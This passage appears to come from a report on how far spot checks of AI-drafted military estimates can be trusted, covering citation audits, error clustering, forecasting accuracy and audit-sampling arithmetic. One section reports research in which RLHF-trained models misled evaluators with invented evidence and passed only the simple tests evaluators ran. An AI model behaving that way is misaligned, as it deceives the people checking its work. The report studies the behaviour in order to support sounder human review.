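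A further analysis avoids part of this problem. The researchers compared each participant's ratings for the three questions before a check with their ratings for the three after it. They expected trust to fall when someone discovered an irrelevant citation, but found no significant change. Trust did not rise after people looked at valid citations either, which counts against the idea that a passed check raises confidence in the rest. The test is limited because a glance at a web address confirms very little, and average ratings were already around 8 out of 10, which left little room for an increase.

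In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no or either-or questions with the help of Theta, an AI system the researchers had invented. Theta was wrong on half the questions. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither, and participants could open the links and read the sources. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

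| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high throughout because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong without help. Explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, so being able to check helped people tell them apart. But sources also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible.

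Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, most people who opened one still answered incorrectly, but 37 percent got the right answer, compared with 24 percent of those who had links and opened none. Those who opened a source also rated Theta's justifications lower, though as in the citation trial, it is unclear which came first. Kim and colleagues point out that people may have opened the sources because the justification seemed poor, or may have rated it lower after reading them.

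Participants also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7 percent) than when it was consistent (83.3 percent). One of Theta's explanations stated that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts the share at roughly half. Comparing these figures with the conclusion exposes the mistake, whereas looking them up would not. A reviewer could find a contradiction the same way if the brigade's draft allowed four days for the regiment to bring up ammunition but elsewhere reported that the ammunition had arrived. However, only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the researchers had not assigned them at random, so differences between the questions may account for some of the effect.

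### The missing experiment

A direct test would give reviewers the same document, arrange for the easy checks to pass for some and fail for others, and measure how readily each group accepts the hard judgments. A search found no such experiment, though one may exist. Madhavan and colleagues came close. They varied an aid's errors on easy trials and measured agreement on difficult ones, but the difficult trials were targets that were harder to detect. Biswas and colleagues varied accuracy across whole tasks, and their participants learned the correct answer after every round, whereas an officer who accepts the four-day estimate may not learn whether it was right until the regiment attacks.

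## Where in a report do a model's errors lie?

The reviewer could infer a good deal about the other 20 claims from her 20 map checks if a language model made mistakes at about the same rate in every kind of claim and scattered them evenly through the text. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly on reports models wrote from web searches. Those reports differ from an enemy estimate in subject and sources, but like one, they mix facts a reader can look up with statements the model had to work out.

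### Working links and unsupported claims

A citation can pass an easy test and fail a harder one. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models act as deep research agents, which search the web repeatedly and then write a report with citations. The researchers put 130 research questions to the agents and applied three tests to each citation:

- **Link works:** the address returns a page.
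- **Relevant content:** the page is about the same topic as the claim.
- **Fact check:** the page supports the specific facts, numbers and dates in the claim.

A program checked whether each link worked, and a language model judged whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. Across the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of each model's links worked and 81 to 96 percent of its sources were relevant, but only 39 to 77 percent supported the claim. Almost every link from GPT-5.4 worked and 94 percent of its sources were relevant, but only 48 percent supported the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 96 percent for relevance and 77 percent for support. A reader who checked only the links and topics would have rated these two models about equally.

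The gap also widened as the models searched more. Onweller and colleagues ran two of the models with different limits on tool calls (searches and page visits).

| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4: relevant | GPT-5.4: supports claim | Claude Opus 4.6: relevant | Claude Opus 4.6: supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 79% | 100% | 80% |
| 10 | 99% | 46% | 92% | 74% |
| 50 | 97% | 38% | 98% | 61% |
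| 150 | 99% | 17% | 100% | 58% |

The researchers suggest that a model combining many passages mixes up which fact came from which passage. This is plausible, but they varied only the amount of searching and did not test the explanation. The models may also have made more specific claims when they had more material, and specific claims are harder to support.

A citation fails the fact check if the page contradicts the claim, doesn't mention it or leaves it uncertain, so these figures are not rates of false claims. The software also assigned a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so some citations probably failed because of sentences they were never meant to support. People reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judging model's verdicts to calibrate it. The researchers work for the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers. More importantly for the brigade, the test covers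 claims that a web page could confirm, so it provides no direct evidence about judgments such as whether a regiment means to attack.

A biomedical audit found a similar pattern with a much lower failure rate. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) collected 4,863 citations that three open-weight models produced while answering unsolved research questions. Only 0.7 percent of the citations pointed to a nonexistent record. Of the rest, 15.9 percent did not support the claim, according to a model that read each paper's title and abstract. The figure was 10.6 percent when a second model, from another developer, judged them.

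Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from how they treat partial support. Jeong's main judging model rated 37 percent of the real citations as fully supporting their claims and 47 percent as partly supporting them, and the remaining 16 percent counted as failures. If partial support had counted as failure, the failure rate would have been 63 percent, about the same as for the weakest commercial model in the study by Onweller and colleagues. Experts have not reviewed either count. Non-experts who spot-checked Jeong's verdicts flagged fewer citations than the judging model did, and their agreement with it was modest.

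One of Jeong's examples shows why a bad citation is weak evidence that the claim is false. A model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine had remained about 91 percent effective against symptomatic disease, which was roughly right, and it named the correct trial. But the identifier it gave led to an unrelated eye study.

Jeong also looked for a link between these wrong citations and how well evidence supported the rest of the answer, and detected none. This is one of the few results that bear on whether accuracy in one part of a text predicts accuracy in another, and it counts against the reviewer's inference. Jeong does not claim, however, that failing to detect a link shows the two are independent. In a related result, nearly all the papers cited in the benchmark's model-written reference answers existed, but about 74 percent of a sample of some 360 citations did not support the claims attached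 to them.

Invented sources are more common in some settings. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested web addresses given by ten models and agents, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Between 5 and 18 percent of the addresses did not work, depending on the model. The researchers classed a dead address as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it, and 3 to 13 percent of addresses met that test. Some real pages were never archived, so this method can mistake a lost page for an invented one.

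Dead links are also easy to remove. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool that tests whether a link works, the share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool does not read the linked page, so it does not remove unsupported claims. If a drafting system has already removed its dead links, a reviewer learns little about the model that wrote the text from finding that every link works.

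Some failures in a report don't belong to any single claim. Dingling Zhang, He Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, sorted the failures in about 1,000 agent-written reports into 14 types. The most common, at 19 percent, was fabrication, meaning professional-sounding terms, methods or references with no factual support. Too little searching made up 16 percent, and shallow analysis and misunderstanding the user's request made up 11 percent each. These are shares of the failures found, so they don't show how often a sentence is wrong. But a reviewer who checks a draft claim by claim could confirm every claim and still miss that the model had searched too little or answered the wrong question.

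### Copying from one source and combining several

The earlier worry about the brigade's draft was that a model can copy a bridge's load limit from a table but has to infer the enemy's timetable. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on that difference. It examines three open-source research systems in which several agents pass text to one another. A searcher extracts or summarises web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. One system adds a reporter, which writes the chapters.

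The method compares each sentence an agent wrote with the material that the agent had received. A sentence counts as a mistake in any of four cases:

- The input does not fully support it.
- It relies on input that had no citation.
- It carries no citation itself.
- Its citations do not cover everything it relies on.

A model made these comparisons, and its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 76 percent of a sample of 50 sentences. The table shows the share of sampled output that contained a mistake.

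| System | Extracts from one page | Summary of one page | Researcher's notes | Orchestrator's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 3.8% | – | 70.8% | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | 6.4% | 0.9% | 46.6% | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | – | 14.9% | 50.0% | 92.5% |

Mistakes were rare among agents that dealt with one page at a time and common among those that combined material. AI-Q's searcher also wrote summaries that each covered all the pages a search had returned, and 62 percent of the sampled sentences in these summaries had mistakes.

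Combining sources seems to be harder for these systems than reporting one, at least on the 20 tasks tested. Part of this gap comes from the test, since a word-for-word extract can fail only by losing its context, while a written sentence can fail in four ways. But the one-page summaries faced the full test and still did well. The gap also doesn't seem to come from developers giving different models to different agents, because the MS-Agent searcher that wrote the nearly faultless summaries ran on the weakest of the models, and in TrajectoryKit the same small model did everything.

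Many of the mistakes were more serious than a missing footnote. In AI-Q, 79 percent of the researcher's mistakes were statements that its input did not support, and these made up more than half of all the sentences sampled from the researcher. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often attached a precise, invented statistic to a source that did not contain it. In a military estimate, such a figure would look like a lookup claim, and a reviewer would have to open the source to find out that it wasn't one.

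The brigade's load limits resemble one-page extracts. The claim that the regiment needs at least four days resembles the researcher's notes, because it probably draws on several reports about fuel, ammunition and movement. But the test by Hirsch and colleagues measures whether a sentence follows from the material supplied, and an estimate has to go further. A shrewd inference about the enemy's intentions would fail the test if no source stated it, while a poor one copied from a mistaken report would pass.

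### How one wrong premise spreads

Suppose the model misreads the date on the reconnaissance report and concludes that the regiment reached the river two days later than it did. It then works out how much ammunition has arrived since, decides that the regiment needs at least four more days, and advises the commander to hold the reserve. That one misreading could make every later conclusion wrong, and the passage would still be consistent.

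*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Muru Zhang, Ofir Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on questions such as whether a given number is prime. The models usually answered yes or no first and explained afterwards. When the answer was wrong, they justified it with further false statements, such as factors that do not divide the number. Yet when shown those false statements separately, ChatGPT identified 67 percent of them as wrong and GPT-4 identified 87 percent. Many current models work through a problem before they answer, which probably makes this mistake rarer, but a later step can still build on an early error.

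Hirsch and colleagues traced such chains by looking for the passage behind each unsupported sentence in a final report, then repeating this with earlier agents until they found where the error had entered. In one chain, a searcher made up a claim, and the researcher and orchestrator both passed it on accurately. Checking the final report against the researcher's notes would not have revealed the error.

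Fewer than half of the errors were inherited, however. In AI-Q, 85 percent of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator and about 15 percent came from earlier agents. In MS-Agent, 47 percent began with the reporter, one step before the end. In TrajectoryKit, all of them began at the last step. Most errors at the last step in AI-Q and MS-Agent concerned citations, and few of those would spoil a later conclusion.

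Error clustering is the tendency of errors to occur together, in one kind of claim, one passage or one chain of reasoning. A little arithmetic shows why the average error rate does not reveal it. If each of *n* claims is right with probability *p*, and each succeeds or fails independently, the probability that all of them are right is

*P* = *pⁿ*

For the brigade's ten judgments and an accuracy of 90 percent, *P* is about 35 percent. Now suppose that all ten depend on one premise that is right 90 percent of the time, and that they are all right or all wrong along with it. The judgments are then all right in nine drafts out of ten and all wrong in the tenth. Average accuracy is still 90 percent, but a spot check works very differently on these drafts than on drafts whose judgments are right or wrong independently.

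Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, use the same formula but warn that it doesn't fit language models, because one misread requirement tends to cause errors in everything that depends on it. They work for Trane Technologies, a maker of heating and cooling equipment, and report that when they used a model, an error early in an analysis led to a coherent but wrong account of an incident. This is a useful example from practice, but they took the general claim from earlier work and say they did not estimate how strongly errors are correlated.

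Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) also start from clustering in a more theoretical paper, *The Architecture of Errors*. They argue that within a fixed kind of work, such as reviewing contracts, a model's failures fall into a small number of recurring types. They cite an existing catalogue that sorts the errors of 83 models into 17 categories, and programming tests in which two error types account for 86 percent of failures. Their theory assumes the rate at which new types appear, and they say nobody has yet measured it properly within one kind of work.

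The number of types also depends on how broadly they are defined, as Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge. One of the two programming errors, AssertionError, is what these tests report when a program runs but gives the wrong answer. A label that broad will cover a large share of failures, whatever caused them. Even a good catalogue only classifies errors after they occur, so the brigade's reviewer can't use it to determine whether the four-day estimate is wrong.

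Some direct measurements of which errors occur together come from fiction. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used another model to find places where a story contradicts itself. Contradictions about facts and details tended to occur in the same stories as contradictions about characters (correlation 0.30), the story's world (0.26) and its timeline (0.18). Errors of style hardly correlated with the others. These correlations are weak to moderate, and they don't show that one error caused another, because the calculation pooled stories from many models, and a weak model or a long story would produce more errors of several kinds at once.

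Longer stories contained more contradictions, and Li and colleagues also recorded where each one appeared. For most of the types they reported, the original fact came on average about a fifth to a quarter of the way through the story, and the contradiction came between about a third and halfway through. Some of this pattern follows from the definition, because a contradiction has to come after the fact it contradicts. The distance between the two is more informative for a reviewer, and it averaged about 30 percent of the story's length for contradictions about geography and about dates or times. In an eight-paragraph estimate, that would put the two statements two or three paragraphs apart, so a reviewer who checked one paragraph at a time could miss the conflict.

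The method finds only some of the contradictions. In one trial, the researchers planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories, and the checking model found 55 percent of them. Two professional web novelists, paid a dollar a story, found 17 percent. The novelists finished all 200 stories within two days, so low pay and haste may partly explain their poor result, but it fits the evidence from peer review that people miss errors in text they have been asked to examine.

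Rao and colleagues found that errors in non-fiction are concentrated in particular subjects. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4 percent of the web addresses in answers about mathematics did not work, compared with 17 percent in answers about healthcare and medicine. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* found that reports with too little searching were also more likely to contain fabrication. The researchers interpret this link as causal, with models inventing content when they lack evidence. The correlation fits that account but would also appear if difficult questions caused both problems.

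There is fair evidence that a model's errors cluster by subject and by task, and some evidence that an error in one step of reasoning leads to errors in later steps. None of this work measured how strongly errors in the judgments of a staff estimate are correlated.

### How accurate are a model's judgments?

A claim that is hard to check isn't necessarily more likely to be false, because the difficulty of checking depends on the evidence the reviewer has, while the chance of error depends on the drafter's evidence and skill. For example, a model could misquote a manual, which is easy to check, and still be a good judge of whether an attack is coming, which is much harder to check.

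Forecasting tournaments are the best place to look, because they put numbers on judgments that nobody could check at the time and score them once the outcome is known. A common measure is the Brier score. If *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score for one question is

*B* = (*f* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who gives an attack an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Researchers also check whether forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time.

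In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Danny Halawi, Fred Zhang and colleagues built a system that searched for news and then forecast questions from public forecasting sites. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd of human forecasters. The system matched the crowd on questions where the crowd was unsure, but both scored about 0.24 on those, barely better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time.

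Other results put models and people closer to parity. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), combined the forecasts of 12 models on 31 yes-or-no questions and compared them with those of 925 people in a forecasting tournament. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, although with only 31 questions the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The models also leaned towards yes, with an average forecast above 50 percent even though the outcomes divided almost evenly. A staff that asked a model for the probability that the regiment will attack would therefore have reason to ask also for the probability that it will stay where it is, and to check that the two add up to 100 percent.

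The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which continually compares forecasts by people and models. In its October 2025 results, several models did better than ordinary members of the public, but superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments, still did better than the models. Superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where lower is better. Extrapolating the trend, the institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. GPT-4.5 is now an old model, and newer ones may well have narrowed or closed the gap.

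These results make it hard to argue that a reviewer should distrust a model's judgments simply because they are judgments, but they don't show that she can trust the three in her estimate. Tournament questions are clearly worded and have a set date for resolution, and forecasters can usually find relevant public information. Even the ForecastBench questions on armed conflict are about things like the number of recorded events in a country. The regiment's commander, by contrast, is hiding his plan, and the draft may rest on a few reports that the model cannot test. A model with a good average over hundreds of questions can also easily be wrong on any one of them.

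None of these comparisons measured whether a model that gets more facts right also forecasts better within the same document. The reviewer would need to know this before using the bridges as evidence about the timetable.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues tested several generations of models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting data, and ranked the questions by how hard people would find them. The models made more errors on harder questions, but they also made errors on easy ones. The researchers found no level of difficulty low enough for users to assume that the answers were right.

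In the study, newer models had improved mainly on the harder questions. They also declined fewer questions, and gave wrong answers to some that older models had avoided. People asked to check the answers often accepted wrong ones. All the models tested are now several generations old, and every question had a known answer. For the brigade, the result is a reason to check simple facts even when the model handles difficult analysis well, and to be careful about assuming that success on simple facts carries over to harder work.

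Training can also change how errors look. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people approve of, or that a second model predicts they would approve of. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and ten minutes for each program.

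After the training, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, but it was hardly more likely to be correct. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent under one version of the training and from 47 to 70 percent under another. For programs, the share rose by 18 points. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, or with arguments that were consistent but untrue.

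The programming half of the experiment closely resembles the partial-checking trap. In a trial run, Wen and colleagues noticed that evaluators typically tested a program with two or three simple inputs, so they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest of a problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem. The trained model's programs passed the evaluators' own tests and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, but failed other tests. Passing a simple test became a weaker sign that the rest of the program worked, because the training selected for passing simple tests.

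Both models had only about seven billion parameters, and the evaluators had little time, so the effect may be quite different in size for the models that staffs use now. Developers also train current models on mathematics and programming tasks where software can check the complete answer, which should reduce the reward for work that only looks right. But software cannot check whether a regiment will need four days to get ready, and for judgments like that, developers probably still rely largely on whether a person or another model rates the answer as convincing.

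## What does a clean spot check prove?

In a spot check, a reviewer checks some of a document's claims to judge the whole. If she picks the claims at random, she can calculate how much a clean result proves. The brigade's reviewer picked hers for convenience, so suppose instead that she numbers the 30 lookup claims, draws 20 by lot and finds all 20 correct. Assume for now that she would recognise any error she looked at.

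### Twenty correct claims out of 30

If *K* of the 30 lookup claims are wrong, she sees no error only when all *K* fall among the ten claims she did not draw. The probability of that is

*P* = C(10, *K*) / C(30, *K*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With one wrong claim, *P* is 10/30. With two, one has to be among the ten undrawn claims and the other among the nine that remain, so *P* is 10/30 × 9/29.

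| Wrong claims among the 30 | Chance that all 20 drawn are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% |
| 2 | 10.3% |
| 3 | 3.0% |
| 4 | 0.8% |

At 95 percent confidence, statisticians rule out any number of errors that would give a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. Three errors would give a clean result only 3 percent of the time, so the reviewer can conclude at that confidence level that at most two of the 30 lookup claims are wrong. The probability that at most two are wrong also depends on how common errors were likely to be before she started checking, so it need not be 95 percent.

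The result is fairly strong evidence against several errors but weak evidence against just one, because she would miss a single wrong claim a third of the time. She would have to check 29 of the 30 claims to bring that chance below 5 percent. If one wrong load limit could ruin the plan, she should look up that limit rather than rely on the random sample to include it.

All of this applies only to the claims that could have been picked for checking, and none of the judgments could have been. Her 20 checks would still come out clean if all ten judgments were wrong. The lowest limit she can put on errors in the whole estimate is therefore 12 in 40 claims, with two among the lookup claims and ten among the judgments.

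If she forgot this and treated her 20 claims as a random half of all 40, the same formula would give her a limit of four errors. That is a third of the correct limit, even with no mistakes in her arithmetic or map reading.

### The rule of three

Staffs may also use models to fill databases or write long annexes with thousands of lookup claims. In a pool that large, removing a few claims hardly changes what is left. If a share *p* of the claims is wrong, the chance that *n* random ones are all correct is close to

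(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

The 95 percent limit is the value of *p* that makes this 0.05. For small *p* it is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule of three, for more than 30 patients, to surgeons who had performed an operation many times without a particular complication. After 100 operations without the complication, a surgeon can rule out a rate above about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence, but cannot claim that the rate is zero.

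For 20 checks the rule gives a limit of 15 percent, slightly above the exact figure of 13.9 percent. Sixty clean checks give a limit of about 5 percent, and about 300 give 1 percent. Once the pool is large, its size hardly matters, so 60 clean checks give about the same limit for 100,000 claims as for 10,000. The brigade's reviewer has a tighter limit of two errors in 30, or about 7 percent, because she checked two thirds of a small pool.

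Auditors use the same arithmetic. *AS 2315* is the audit sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the audits of companies listed in the United States. In one of the standard's examples, an auditor tests a control, such as a rule that a manager must approve each payment. The auditor can tolerate staff ignoring the rule up to 5 percent of the time, tests 60 payments and finds that staff followed it every time. The auditor may then conclude that the risk that the true rate is above 5 percent is acceptably low. If the true rate were 5 percent, 60 clean results would occur 4.6 percent of the time. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, calculated that large audit firms' settings for such tests imply samples of 22 to 59 items. A sample of 22 corresponds to a tolerable rate of 10 percent at 90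 percent confidence, and a sample of 59 to a tolerable rate of 5 percent at 95 percent confidence.

### When easy checks do inform judgments

The reviewer may know something that the sampling calculation leaves out, such as that drafts with accurate facts usually have sound judgments too. If so, 20 correct facts are some evidence about the judgments. Bayesian statistics can measure how much by starting with a prior, a statement of how likely each possibility was before the check, and revising it based on the result.

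When a check finds no errors, the estimated error rate depends heavily on the choice of prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for putting existing knowledge into the prior, partly because priors meant to be neutral can produce conflicting estimates. After 20 clean checks, a prior that treats every error rate as equally likely gives an expected rate of 4.5 percent, while Jeffreys' prior, another standard neutral choice, gives 2.4 percent. The paper also warns that using a 95 percent limit as a cautious estimate can backfire when somebody uses it in a later calculation or decision.

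A simple model shows what the reviewer's 20 checks are worth. Suppose that a draft's error rate on lookup claims is either 2 or 20 percent, and that its error rate on judgments is either 10 or 50 percent. Before the check, each of the two rates is equally likely to be low or high. Let *c* be the correlation between them, so that the probability that a draft with a low lookup rate also has a low judgment rate is

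(1 + *c*) / 2

If *c* is 0, this is 50 percent and accurate facts are no guide to the judgments. If *c* is 1, it is 100 percent. If *c* is 0.3, it is 65 percent. The calculation for *c* = 0.3 takes three steps:

1. Twenty clean checks would occur 66.8 percent of the time at the low lookup rate (0.98²⁰) and 1.2 percent of the time at the high one (0.8²⁰). The probability that the lookup rate is low therefore rises from 50 to 98.3 percent.
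2. The probability that the judgment rate is low becomes 0.983 × 0.65 + 0.017 × 0.35, or 64.5 percent.
3. The expected judgment error rate becomes 0.645 × 10 percent + 0.355 × 50 percent, or 24.2 percent.

The table gives the expected judgment error rate for other numbers of checks and other values of *c*.

| Clean checks of lookup claims | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.3 | *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 30% |
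| 5 | 30% | 27% | 21% |
| 10 | 30% | 25% | 15% |
| 20 | 30% | 24% | 11% |
| Unlimited | 30% | 24% | 10% |

The reviewer's hour checking the bridges was very informative about the enemy's timetable if the two rates go together perfectly, and uninformative if they are unrelated. With *c* at 0.3, the first 20 checks lower the expected rate by 5.8 percentage points, and all further checks together lower it by another 0.2. By then she is almost certain that the lookup claims are accurate. She still doesn't know whether accurate lookup claims go with sound judgments, and more lookup checks on this draft cannot resolve that.

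The brigade's conclusion depends on all three key judgments being right. If judgments are right or wrong independently of each other at a given error rate, the chance of that is 43 percent before any checks. Twenty clean checks raise it to 51 percent with *c* at 0.3 and to 72 percent with *c* at 1. So even if facts and judgments were perfectly linked, a commander would face a 28 percent chance that at least one judgment behind the draft's case for holding the reserve back and sending it north was wrong.

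If three of the 20 lookup claims were wrong, the expected judgment error rate with *c* at 0.3 would rise from 30 to 36 percent, about as much as a clean result lowers it.

These percentages depend on invented error rates. For example, if a draft's judgment error rate had to be either 25 or 35 percent, 20 clean checks would lower the expected rate from 30 to 25 percent even with *c* at 1. The size of *c* for staff estimates is also unknown. Jeong's biomedical audit found no detectable link between wrong citations and the support for the rest of an answer, which is a reason not to assume that *c* is close to 1.

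### Errors that come together

A model's errors tend to cluster by task and subject, which can change what a spot check proves. Suppose the reviewer could conclusively check any of the 40 claims, including the judgments, but has time for only ten. Four of the 40 are wrong.

If she draws ten claims at random, the chance that she misses all four errors is

C(36, 10) / C(40, 10) = 30 percent

Where the errors are doesn't affect her chance of missing them all, because any four claims are as likely as any other four to be left out of a random draw. But reading isolated sentences is awkward, so she might prefer to choose two of the eight paragraphs at random and check all five claims in each, which is also ten claims. Her chance of missing every error then depends on how many paragraphs contain errors.

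| Where the four errors lie | Ten random claims miss all four | Two random paragraphs miss all four |
|---|---|---|
| One in each of four paragraphs | 30% | 21% |
| In two paragraphs | 30% | 54% |
| In one paragraph | 30% | 75% |

When all four errors are in the same paragraph, 21 of the 28 possible pairs of paragraphs leave it out. Both methods still find one error on average, but the reader who checks two paragraphs gets a clean result three-quarters of the time and finds all four errors the rest of the time.

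She should therefore conclude less from two clean paragraphs than from ten clean claims chosen at random. Ten clean random claims let her rule out more than nine errors among the 40 at 95 percent confidence. She can't rule out errors in five of the eight paragraphs after reading two clean ones, because she would still pick two of the three error-free paragraphs 11 percent of the time. Those five paragraphs hold 25 claims, all of which could be wrong.

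These figures leave out one advantage of reading whole paragraphs. A reviewer who reads the whole passage on ammunition may notice that its last sentence does not follow from the others, which she would probably miss if she sampled only one sentence. She could read one paragraph for its reasoning and still sample separate claims from the rest of the draft.

Random sampling is a poor way to check a few claims that matter far more than the others, so the reviewer needs to select the three key judgments deliberately. If she drew 20 of the 40 claims at random, her sample would include all three only 12 percent of the time, and would include none of them just as often.

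### What the audit standard requires

Under the auditing standard, an auditor should individually examine any item for which even a small sampling risk would be unacceptable, such as one large enough to distort the accounts by itself. The rest can be sampled. *Characteristics of Audit Sampling* (AICPA, 2017), a chapter in the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' guide, gives the example of a company that has bought $2 million of buildings and equipment. Five large purchases account for $1.6 million and 400 small ones for the other $400,000. An auditor might examine all five large purchases, covering 80 percent of the money. Whether to sample the other 400 depends on the risk of serious error in the remaining $400,000, not on the 80 percent already examined.

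The brigade's reviewer, by contrast, examined only small items. Although she covered half the document, her check is no better a guide to the rest. According to the AICPA chapter, whether a sample is representative depends on how the auditor selected it, not on its size.

The PCAOB's rules for drawing and using a sample apply closely to an estimate.

| Rule | In an audit | In the brigade's estimate |
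|---|---|---|
| The population must suit the objective | To find purchases missing from the accounts, sample later payments, because the missing purchases are not in the accounts | To test the judgments, draw from the judgments |
| Every item needs a chance of selection | Draw at random from all the items, or take every twentieth one | Put the foreign-language report and the hard-to-find citation in the draw |
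| Results project only to the items sampled from | Extend the error found in a sample of payments to the payments it came from | Extend the result for lookup claims to the other lookup claims |

An auditor who applies the last of these rules scales up the errors found in the sample. In the standard's example, the auditor examines 50 of 1,000 items and finds that they overstate the accounts by $3,000. Since 50 is a twentieth of 1,000, the projected overstatement is $60,000. The auditor then adds any errors from items examined individually and compares the total with the tolerable amount of error. This procedure does not estimate the error in accounts that the auditor never sampled.

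The most useful rule for judgments concerns items that an auditor selects but cannot examine, perhaps because the paperwork is missing. The auditor can leave them unexamined if the conclusion about the accounts would still hold assuming those items were wrong. Otherwise, the auditor should consider other procedures that could provide enough evidence.

The brigade's reviewer can apply this test to the three key judgments in a few minutes:

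- Suppose that the regiment means only to hold its bank. The plan to send the reserve north loses its purpose, and the commander could use those troops elsewhere.
- Suppose that it could attack in two days. Holding the reserve back could then leave the brigade without it when the attack comes.
- Suppose that it will cross by the southern bridge. The reserve would go to the wrong place.

The draft's conclusion fails in all three cases, so her map checks don't justify leaving these judgments unexamined. This follows from the definition of a key judgment, but by going through the cases she also learns what is at stake in each. An error about the timetable could be disastrous within days, while an error about the enemy's intention might only keep troops idle.

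Each of the seven other judgments passes the test on its own, but she should also suppose that several are wrong together. If the radio silence is only a broken transmitter and the fuel would last one day, the case for an imminent attack looks much weaker, although neither error alone would overturn the conclusion. The same test helps with the ten lookup claims she did not check. If the conclusion would change with the northern bridge's load limit, she should look up that limit even if the draw did not select it.

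The comparison with auditing has limits. An auditor can add up misstatements in dollars and compare the total with a tolerable amount, but an analyst can't do this with errors about an enemy's intentions. Analysts can suppose that a judgment is wrong to see how much depends on it, but this doesn't show how likely it is to be wrong.

The auditor should also consider why the item was impossible to examine, since missing paperwork may be a sign of poor records or fraud. The reason matters for the reviewer too. She cannot confirm the regiment's plan because the enemy is hiding it, which is ordinary. But if she cannot confirm a judgment because the draft cites a report that nobody can find, she has reason to distrust more of the draft.

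The standard is stricter for tests of controls, where an auditor who cannot examine a selected item should ordinarily count it as a failure. By that standard, if the reviewer drew 20 claims from all 40 and could settle none of the judgments, her sample would contain five failures on average and would not count as a clean check, even if every lookup claim in it was correct.

### Errors that no sample would show

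The calculations so far concern sampling risk, the risk that the claims a reviewer checks differ from those she leaves unchecked. The PCAOB's standard separates this from nonsampling risk, which remains even if she examines every claim. Nonsampling risk can arise because a procedure does not suit its purpose or because she fails to recognise an error in a document she examines. An amended version of the standard's paragraph on nonsampling risk takes effect on 15 December 2026.

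The earlier result is weaker if the reviewer notices a wrong claim only half the time when she checks it. If she again draws 20 of the 30 lookup claims and finds nothing wrong, she can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the 30 contain at most seven errors, compared with at most two if she never missed one. The peer reviewers in the *BMJ* trial noticed fewer than half of the errors. Looking up a distance is much easier than finding a flaw in a medical paper, so a rate of one half may be too low for map checks. It could easily be too high for checking whether a cited manual supports a claim.

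According to the standard, auditors can reduce nonsampling risk to a negligible level through adequate planning, supervision and proper conduct of the firm's work. That seems optimistic for an estimate, because supervision cannot provide a test for a claim that nobody in the headquarters knows how to check. Checking more claims does not reduce the risk either, because an unsuitable test gives the same clean result on 30 claims as on 20.

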